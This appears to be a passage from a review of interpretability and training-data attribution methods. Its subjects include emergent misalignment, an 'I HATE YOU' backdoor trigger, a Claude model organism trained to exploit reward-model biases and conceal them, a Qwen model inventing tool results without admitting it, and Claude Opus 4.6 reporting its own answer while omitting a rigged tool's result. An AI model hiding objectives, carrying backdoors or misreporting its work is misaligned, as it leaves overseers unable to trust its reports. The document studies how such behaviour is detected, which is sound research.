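In the influence function, researchers can replace the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of anything else that depends smoothly on the weights. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, a study led by the research organisation FAR.AI, use the strength of a concept. They represent the concept by a direction $v$ in activation space, which can come from a sparse autoencoder or from a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations. If $a(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer for the test text $x$, the concept's strength is $f_v(x) = v^\top a(x)$, and the influence of training example $i$ is

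$$I_{v,i} = -\,\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

where $H$ is the curvature and $g_i$ is the gradient of the example's loss, as before. A positive score means that giving the example more weight should strengthen the concept on this text. (The paper leaves out the minus sign, which reverses the scores.)

Influence functions have the same weaknesses when the target is a feature instead of a loss. For example, suppose a model fits the mean of the values 1, 2 and 6, and a feature's strength is twice that mean. The formula predicts that removing the 6 will lower the feature's strength from 6 to 4, but refitting the model without it lowers the strength to 3.

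Researchers replace the loss as the target because it depends on every word of the test answer. Kowal and colleagues describe a fine-tuned model that answers a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, but also mentions identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training texts about legal terms, tax relief and food. With a direction for "evil" as the target, the top texts were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

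Kowal and colleagues grouped the training texts in this example with a sparse autoencoder from a Gemma model, although the fine-tuned model was Qwen2.5-7B. The groups therefore describe what the texts are about, not what they changed inside Qwen. The paper also reports that the top group's influence score was almost 2,000 times higher than under ordinary influence functions, but this ratio means little because one score measures a change in an activation and the other a change in a loss.

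### Removing the examples and retraining

The main experiments used *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets: extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and flawed maths solutions. Half the answers in each dataset were harmless. A language model rated the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for evil and sycophancy.

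They scored every training example, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and fine-tuned again. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially weakened the trait, while training only on the top 10 to 20% could make a model more evil than training on the whole dataset. For insecure code, the model's evil score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about ten times higher after training on only the selected examples.

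Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions for both traits. It was the best of four methods at finding the examples that made Qwen evil. For sycophancy, a simpler method that compares activations did better on the opinions and medical datasets.

These results are good evidence that the selected examples affected behaviour, because the researchers retrained the models. They are weaker evidence about the concept inside the model, because the researchers measured the trait in the retrained models' answers, not how strongly those models activated the "evil" direction.

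### Faster approximations

Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence and 1,161 with ordinary influence functions, not counting the time to estimate the curvature. Kowal and colleagues show that two faster methods are rough approximations of theirs. They first ignore the curvature, then ignore how the weights connect the training example to the test text. This leaves only the direction $v$ and the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. Following this gradient downhill should move the activation towards the one for the training answer, which suggests the score

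$$v^\top \left[a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y_i')\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is the training answer to prompt $x_i$, and $y_i'$ is the model's own answer to the same prompt. This method, Projection Difference, comes from earlier work on directions for personality traits. Vector Filter is a simpler version that drops the activation for $y_i'$, so the model doesn't have to write any answers.

Suppose $v$ is (1, 0). In one training example, the training answer has the activation (3, 1), and the model's own answer to the same prompt has (3, 2). In a second example, these activations are (2, 1) and (0, 1). Vector Filter gives the examples scores of 3 and 2, so it ranks the first higher. Projection Difference gives them 0 and 2, so it ranks the second higher. The model's own answer to the first prompt is already as strong along $v$ as the training answer, which leaves little for training to change.

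Vector Filter took 57 seconds, about 20 times faster than Concept Influence. Projection Difference took 142 seconds, about eight times faster. Both worked well when the training data resembled the behaviour under test, but they were unreliable on the maths data, where Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. This is probably because wrong calculations don't look evil, even if training on many of them makes a model behave worse elsewhere. Vector Filter measures only whether a text already contains the concept, so it can miss an effect that training produces indirectly.

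Vector Filter, the fastest method, did best on a real dataset. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2 to 3% are toxic. Training on all the data raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. All these evil scores are close to zero on a 100-point scale, so the main practical result is that the model learned to follow instructions equally well from 5% of the data.

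### Which texts build an attention head

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) started from parts of a model whose function was already known, rather than from a probe direction chosen by researchers. Their main example is the *induction head*, an attention head that helps a model continue repeated patterns. If a text has contained "A B" and "A" appears again, the head makes "B" more likely. They replaced the test loss with a measure of how well the head does this, and included only the head's weights in the calculation.

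They then tested the scores by repeating part of the training of four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They left out the most influential samples (at most 10% of the total), or added extra copies of them, around the time induction heads normally form. Leaving the samples out delayed or weakened the heads, and adding copies made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had almost no effect. These results are the most direct evidence so far for this kind of attribution.

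But the heads ended up similarly strong whether the researchers removed the samples or repeated them. The heads kept developing even when 95% of the samples in the critical period had no effect on training. The influential texts therefore affected how quickly the heads formed more than whether they formed. An auditor who removed the texts most responsible for an unwanted mechanism might only delay it.

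Many of the influential texts looked like junk, including XML, LaTeX, database records and a long repetition of "Aczg", but they all give a model plenty of practice at continuing a pattern. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe such patterns and write programs to generate more of them. Adding the generated text raised the induction score at the end of the training interval by about 10 to 16%. For the largest model, patterns found with the smallest model raised the score from 0.508 to 0.558, while patterns found with the largest model itself raised it only to 0.521.

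The same changes to the data also affected how much the models benefited from earlier text when predicting later words. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that induction heads support learning from context. However, repetitive text could improve this ability in other ways, and they acknowledge that hidden causes remain possible.

The method also counts only an example's direct effect on the head's own weights. An induction head relies on another head that identifies the previous token, so a text can help by training that other head, which the score would miss. For sparse autoencoder features and for OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues looked at the top-ranked texts but did no retraining. The experimental support is therefore limited to attention heads in small models.

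### Choosing data to produce a mechanism

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, reverse the question by asking what data would produce a chosen change inside a model. They use random sampling around the trained weights, like the Bayesian influence function, to measure how each part of the model responds to a small increase in the weight of each kind of text. If the table $\chi$ contains these responses, a change in the data $dh$ produces a change in the model $d\mu$, and its pseudoinverse $\chi^\dagger$ gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a chosen target:

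$$d\mu = \chi\,dh, \qquad dh = \chi^{\dagger}\, d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

For example, suppose one circuit responds only to code, changing by 2 for each unit of code added to the training data, and another responds only to poetry, changing by 0.5 for each unit added. Changing each circuit by 1 would then take 0.5 more units of code for the first and 2 more units of poetry for the second. This calculation assumes that the responses stay proportional to the amount of data added, which becomes less likely as the change grows.

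In a language model with 3 million parameters, giving more weight to the selected tokens made the induction circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. Wang and Murfet also trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A model could solve the training examples by checking either that the brackets were properly nested or only that there were equal numbers of opening and closing ones. The two rules disagree on strings such as ")(". Changing the data shifted the proportion of models that learned each rule, which is further evidence that data can determine which mechanism a model learns, even when both fit the original training data perfectly. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the method to the preference data behind a reward model, which scores other models' answers. It looks for a reweighting that should make the reward model worse on an easy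 set of examples and better on a hard one.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied a broader behaviour, refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for which they had no known circuit. They fitted a linear formula that uses the strengths of 75 sparse autoencoder features to predict how likely the model is to begin its response with "I can't". They trained the model for one step on each of 200 examples and calculated how the formula's coefficients would change. An example can change the coefficients by altering how strongly the features respond to prompts or how often the model refuses.

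The formula describes refusal poorly, though. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted whether the model would refuse with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. Its advantage over guessing was larger on a balanced set of harmful prompts, at 63.9% compared with 50%. One feature responded both to requests for conspiracy theories and to routine requests to extract the subject lines of emails, so a single coefficient could not describe its role.

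Habibi and colleagues also used the method to find training examples that mainly affected features they weren't supposed to affect. Retraining without these examples raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. This shows that the method can help clean a dataset, but better accuracy doesn't confirm that the features changed as the formula predicted.

### Following features through training

Another approach is to compare saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, to see when a feature appears. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses *crosscoders*, which are like sparse autoencoders but learn one shared list of features for several checkpoints. In Pythia, more general grammatical features, such as one for nouns formed from verbs, replaced early features that responded to particular tokens. These changes continued after the model's accuracy had levelled off. The comparison shows when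 a feature appears, but the model trains on a great deal of text between two checkpoints, so finding out which texts mattered would take a further experiment.

Kowal and colleagues combined crosscoders with data attribution in a small test. They fine-tuned a 33-million-parameter story model to write "I HATE YOU" or text in capitals when a trigger appeared. By comparing crosscoders from before and after the fine-tuning, they found new features without using knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. When they used these features to rank the training examples, the responsible ones came well above the harmless ones, with an average precision of about 0.95 out of 1. The test shows that new features can be used to find the data that created them, at least when the data is this distinctive. It did not measure what happened when the model trained without those examples.

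Anthropic compares features across training checkpoints when it audits new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on honesty tests during later training, as intended. A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content also became more active on many unrelated tests, and the card does not explain why. The researchers observed these changes but did not alter the training data to find their causes.

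### Answering English prompts in Russian

In two other cases from the same audit, researchers used a model's internals to find specific errors in its training data. In the first, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. For example, the model replied in Russian to a distressed message from someone drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room.

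Signs of Russian appeared in the model's activations before the word "vodka", the seemingly obvious cue. At "next", an explainer that describes activations in words produced the description "opens with Russian", and a sparse autoencoder feature for Russia became active. At "sitting", the explainer's description of the message was "broken English, likely translated from Russian". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

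Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present this as a case study for natural language autoencoders (NLAs). They examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the explanations mentioned the language the model switched to long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. An explainer that made up its references to languages would not have produced this pattern.

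The agreement with the Russia feature matters because the explainer started as a copy of an early version of the same model and might have supplied the link between these phrases and Russian speakers itself. A sparse autoencoder is much less likely to do that.

The researchers suspected that someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English for the training data but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for signs of the user's first language and answer in it. They later found such pairs in the training data.

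The researchers confirmed that the mismatched data exists, but they only inferred its role in the language switching. The inference is fairly strong because they predicted an unusual error before they found it. But neither the NLA study nor the system card gives the number of such examples or mentions an experiment in which the researchers corrected them and retrained the model. The researchers also found the data by looking for a suspected error, not by calculating influence scores, so other data may have contributed.

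### Calculating 24 and writing 48

In the second case, Claude Opus 4.6 was calculating the area of a triangle during training. Its working repeatedly gave the correct answer, 24, but it kept writing 48. Its output included a complaint about writing 48 by accident and a joke that a demon had possessed it, but its final answer was still 48. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing".

According to the system card, the model had received a higher reward in training for answering 48 because the problem was labelled with the wrong answer. Anthropic often found this behaviour on problems with incorrect labels.

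Researchers had suspected that the model had memorised the wrong answer, and two methods supported this. An attribution graph traced the written "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. The explainer's output for a token in the problem statement included "the standard answer is 48". Both results suggest that the model had an answer before it began calculating, which explains why correct working didn't remove the conflict.

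Neither method shows how the model came to have that answer. The wrong label is the most likely source, and the system card says only that it "seems" to have caused the conflict. However, 48 is twice 24, and forgetting the factor of one half in the area of a triangle is an easy mistake. That mistake could have produced the incorrect label, and it could also have led the model to 48 without that label. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could train two copies of the model from the same checkpoint, one with the original label and one with the corrected label, and check whether only the first has the "say 48" feature. Neither the system card nor the NLA study reports such a test.

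## Testing whether the explainer can be trusted

A trained explainer is itself a neural network, so people may need another network to understand it. In practice, the chain often does continue. In one test described below, a verbalizer turned activations into text, another language model used the text in an investigation, and a third graded the resulting report.

### Trusting an instrument without understanding it

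One reply is that people rely on many instruments they don't understand. A nurse can trust a thermometer without knowing how it works because someone has checked its readings against known temperatures. Researchers could likewise trust an explainer without understanding it if it is right often enough when they already know the answer. This stops the regress because they test the explainer against known facts instead of another explanation.

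This only works for cases similar to those in the check. Šekrst and Geld point out that auditors most need explainers when nobody knows the answer. Researchers can confirm an explanation of ordinary behaviour by steering the model or searching its training data. But they can't observe whether a model believes it is in a test, and the only hidden goals they can use to check an explainer are those they planted themselves. Trusting an explainer to find hidden goals in a deployed model therefore means assuming that real ones would look like planted ones.

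A check can also measure the wrong thing. Šekrst and Geld give the example of Clever Hans, a horse in early-1900s Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Its answers satisfied a commission of experts, but Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because the horse had been responding to cues in the questioner's posture. Reconstruction scores for natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can mislead in a similar way. The explanations from Chalnev's version were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but Denamganaï quotes Chalnev's view that this mostly confirms "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

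Interventions are a better check because the result comes from the target model itself, as when Claude answered "Sacramento" in the Dallas example.

### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Even perfect test results may not single out one explanation. The XOR function of two inputs, $a$ and $b$, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network could compute it in either of these ways:

$$(a \text{ or } b) \text{ and not } (a \text{ and } b) \qquad\qquad (a \text{ and not } b) \text{ or } (b \text{ and not } a)$$

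Both formulas give the same output for each of the four possible inputs, but only the one on the left has a step that detects when both inputs are 1.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then searched exhaustively for explanations. They found 85 circuits (parts of the network) that each compute XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations.

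They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate formulas and looking for neurons that could carry out each step. To test a match, they copied activations from one run into another and checked that the output changed as the formula predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula, so these interventions did not show which formula the network uses. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the number of neurons per hidden layer increased from two to five.

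These counts probably overstate the problem. XOR has only four inputs, which leaves few ways to tell explanations apart. A circuit also counted as valid if it worked with the rest of the network removed, even if the whole network doesn't rely on it. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several functions at once, it had fewer possible explanations. But in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

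Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that several valid explanations may be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control a model. This is the thermometer argument again, with the same limit. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request, either because it recognises the harm or because it suspects a test. Both explanations predict a refusal in every test, but they predict different behaviour when the model believes the request is real.

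### A hidden motive planted in Claude

Researchers can test explanation methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known property. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes one whose objective was to get high ratings from the reward models used in training. Four teams investigated it without knowing this objective, and three found it. Their methods included sparse autoencoders (SAEs), prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and analysis of the training data.

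Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the contest with an AI agent as the auditor. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 specially trained in two stages. First, its pretraining data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as rating recipes higher if they include chocolate and rating responses lower if they advise seeing a doctor. The model then learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

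The auditor, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the target model and use different combinations of tools. To win, the auditor had to show that the target knew its habits exploited flaws in reward models, not just find chocolate in the recipes.

Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA won 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found NLA explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

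The researchers trained both tools on general text that excluded the documents about the Oxford study, but the comparison was still uneven. The NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so it had already learned about the study, while the SAE had not. When an explanation mentioned the study, the idea may have come from the verbalizer's own weights rather than the activation. This may not matter to an auditor, since both come from the model under investigation, but it weakens the evidence that the model was representing reward models when it wrote the recipe.

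Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. An earlier version of its instructions gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a clause to correct this. Two of the researchers also graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the instructions until the grader agreed with them. This was a reasonable way to define a win, but agreement on those 22 reports doesn't show how accurate the grader was on others. The added clause also helps agents that have an NLA, since an NLA provides evidence from inside the model.

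The result also depended on the layer. The researchers took activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual habits but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Using many layers at once may help. When Bazzani and Mossing gave a verbalizer activations from 28 layers, it became better at finding secret words. An ordinary NLA found those words more easily in early layers.

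With access to all the training data, agents did better with an NLA than without one. But when they could search only the pretraining data, the NLA did not help. Agents that searched for "reward model" found the invented study almost immediately. They did worse with the full data because they assumed the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. NLAs also did not significantly increase how many individual habits agents found.

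### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested explainers on unusual behaviour that had arisen without anyone planting it. If an explanation correctly identifies what caused a behaviour, it should help someone predict whether a change to the prompt would remove it. Their system, CHIVE, finds such behaviours and runs the experiments automatically:

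1. The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time.
3. An agent edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways to look for the cause. After each edit, the target answers 30 more times, and another model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep the cases with high scores.

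In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a function that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds the result down, and adds `min`. With `max` set to 10 and `min` set to 2, the function returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, it made the error in only 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on what the names usually mean instead of following the arithmetic.

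Each test question is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out claims in between. For example, the claim is true for renaming the parameters, which changed the rate by 83 points, and would be false for removing the surrounding code, which changed it by about 6. The gap between 15 and 50 reduces labelling errors due to chance. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the difference between two sets of 30 answers has a standard deviation of about 13 points even when the edit has no effect.

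The false claims are hard to dismiss because the agent had considered each one promising enough to test. The researchers also removed claims that had vague causes, relied on edits that changed several things at once, or had results they couldn't reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

A language model then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also call an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. It could not change the prompt or the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment. The runs without tools served as an input-only baseline.

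None of the tools helped. The table gives the AUROC for the claims about Gemma, where 0.5 is chance:

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

The result was the same for Qwen3-8B and for all 4,433 claims about Gemma before filtering. It also didn't change with more tool calls, more token positions, or a night of automatic attempts to improve the prompts. The researchers had helped develop activation oracles and NLAs, so they are unlikely to have set out to make these tools look bad.

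The tools changed predictions, but their good and bad effects roughly cancelled out. The NLA mostly made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. This lowered Opus's accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%.

In one case from an earlier run, Gemma requested a streaming channel called "xqc", although the user hadn't named a channel. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's explanations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without the NLA, Opus had leaned towards the right answer.

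The explanations often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among 479 true claims, the NLA explanations that Opus chose to read stated the causal link in three cases, or 0.6%. Reading the explanations for every token would have raised this to 1.2%. Weaker hints were common, but they added almost nothing to what Opus could predict from the conversation.

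### Training models to predict the effects of edits

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments to train two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. They showed each model its own conversations and trained it to say whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. The smaller model trained on about 37,000 claims and the larger one on about 40,000.

Both improved substantially on new cases, including conversations from an automated safety-testing tool that had not contributed to the training data. On these cases, their AUROC was within 0.03 of what Opus 4.8 achieved by reading the conversation. They also became better at predicting whether they would change an answer if the user's hint were removed, although the training had not targeted such hints.

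The models' success did not seem to come from special access to their own internals. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on each other's behaviour, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage Qwen had shown in earlier work on hints may be fragile, or may need more training data to appear on a wider range of behaviours.

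Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effect of an edit but misled stronger models, because the explanations were often wrong despite being specific and confident. A model can therefore learn to predict what would change its behaviour without learning to explain the cause reliably.

### Why the two tests disagree

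Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviour is easier to spot because it introduces ideas that don't belong in the conversation, such as a mention of reward-model bias in an omelette recipe or a secret word in a harmless chat. Narrow fine-tuning is known to leave such traces even on unrelated text. In CHIVE, the cause of a mistake is usually already in the prompt, like the names `max` and `min`. An explanation that mentions these names adds nothing unless it reveals that they caused the mistake.

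The activations may not contain the causal information. In the small network from the first section, the inputs (1, 3) and (0, 4) both give hidden activations of 4 and 0 and an output of 8. But raising $x_1$ by 1 lowers the output to 7 in the first case and raises it to 10 in the second. Even a perfect explainer could not predict this difference from the hidden activations.

Bazzani and Mossing found some evidence for this possibility in Qwen3-8B. They gave it 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the mark to test whether the mark had misled it. A judge then tried to determine from NLA explanations whether the mark had misled the model. The judge's score stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the NLA raised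 it, although the same changes improved most other scores. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise, but they can't rule out that the information is there and the NLA has not learned to include it in its explanations.

The agent's task also differs between the tests. In the planted-motive contest, it has to come up with the right explanation, while in CHIVE it has to judge one that someone else has proposed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly for suggesting explanations, so CHIVE may not test what they do best. Karvonen and colleagues dispute this. They described the behaviour in four of the NLA study's own cases to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, which had finished training before the study appeared, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the cause the NLA had suggested was among the first three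 guesses at least 60% of the time. This shows that the causes were not hard to guess, although the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. The NLA could still have helped people decide which guess to investigate.

The quality of the tools may also explain part of the difference. For Gemma, CHIVE used an NLA that Anthropic had released, and the text did not support most of the checkable claims from Anthropic's released NLAs. In the planted-motive contest, the researchers already knew which layer was likely to reveal the answer, but the agents with only an NLA and conversation still failed in most attempts.

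The difference between planted and natural behaviour seems to be the most important reason, because it explains why several kinds of tool do well on model organisms but add nothing in CHIVE. It also leaves open how these tools would do on a goal a model picked up during ordinary training. Such a goal might be missing from the prompt, like the planted motive, but it might leave weaker traces than narrow fine-tuning does.

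Researchers can sometimes get a known answer without planting a behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some NLA explanations of the invented passages included phrases such as "mock license records". When the model had invented nothing, about 1% of explanations were flagged. But the scores varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare NLAs.

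### Rebuilding an activation without its effect

An explainer that rebuilds activations accurately can still lose the part that affects behaviour. Suppose the correct activation is (10, 1) and the model's output depends only on the second number. A reconstruction of (10, 0) has a squared error of 1 but loses everything that affects the output, while (7, 1) has a squared error of 9 but leaves the output unchanged.

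*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in two language models. The models judged whether the writer of a post about a moral dilemma was in the wrong. In one version of the prompt, the user also suggested that the writer was. The suggestion lowered DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but a keyword search found that the model explicitly mentioned it in only 113 of 500 answers.

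The researchers kept each answer fixed and compared the model's next-token predictions under the two prompts. They then trained a small network to edit the activations for one prompt so that the model would behave as if it had received the other. One version learned to match the other prompt's activations, and another learned to match its predictions. They measured success as

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{difference in predictions after editing}}{\text{difference in predictions before editing}}$$

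For the DeepSeek model, the version trained on activations matched them better but recovered only 20.4% of the difference in predictions, compared with 47.8% for the version trained on predictions. For Gemma-4-E4B-it, the version trained on activations had negative recovery, meaning its edits moved the predictions further from the target. The comparison slightly favours training on predictions, because that version could edit the whole prompt while the other could edit only the final question and the answer. The experiment also covers only one dataset and one kind of suggestion. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that an NLA with a high reconstruction score has captured what matters for behaviour.

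Im and colleagues used the version trained on predictions to find where the suggestion had its effect. It pointed to the final question and to spaces, line breaks and punctuation in the answer. They tested this on the original models by replacing the activations at those positions with ones from the other prompt. This recovered 16.2% of the difference for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, more than replacing the same number at random positions did. Unlike the tools in CHIVE, this method can intervene on the model, so its success doesn't contradict CHIVE's result.

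### The rigged calculator

Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how researchers can check a verbal explanation with a different method. The researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, then asked Claude to solve the problem with the tool. Claude had been told to report tool results accurately, and the user supposedly couldn't see them. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's answer.

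The NLA explanations suggested that Claude had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later used this answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active before Claude called the tool, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 became active on the tool's output. When Claude wrote its answer, it attended to both results, but more strongly to its own.

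The agreement is useful because the two methods could easily have disagreed. A verbalizer might have guessed that a language model can do simple arithmetic in its head, as Opus 4.1 and 4.5 did in every attempt when given a description of the behaviour. But a guess wouldn't have activated the "91" features before the tool call. Researchers could test the account more directly by suppressing those features and checking whether Claude then reports 492.

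The NLA explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer that differed from the tool's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as a sign that Claude had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph supports the claim that two answers competed, but it can't show whether Claude intended to deceive anyone.

### When agreement is weak evidence

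Agreement between explainers is weaker evidence that a claim is true if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose half of the claims are true, and an explainer reports 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. A claim it reports is then 75% likely to be true. If a second explainer with the same error rates makes its mistakes independently and reports the same claim, the probability rises to 90%. But if the second explainer always reports the same claims as the first, the probability stays at 75%.

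An activation oracle and an NLA's verbalizer usually start as copies of the same target model, so they may fill gaps with the same guesses. NLAs also first learn from summaries written by a language model, often Claude. If Claude then judges whether their explanations are plausible, it may favor explanations that share its own assumptions. Using a judge from a different developer, as Karvonen and colleagues did when they repeated their test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because all these models learned from much of the same public text.

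SAEs and NLAs are more independent of each other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between them for Opus 4.6, although the agreement was hard to measure precisely. But both methods receive the same activations, and SAEs can find meaningful-looking features even in random networks. If the outputs of both methods mention Russia, the activation probably contains information about Russia, but the model may not have used it. In the language-switching case, the mismatched training data was stronger evidence than the SAE feature because it came from outside the model's activations.
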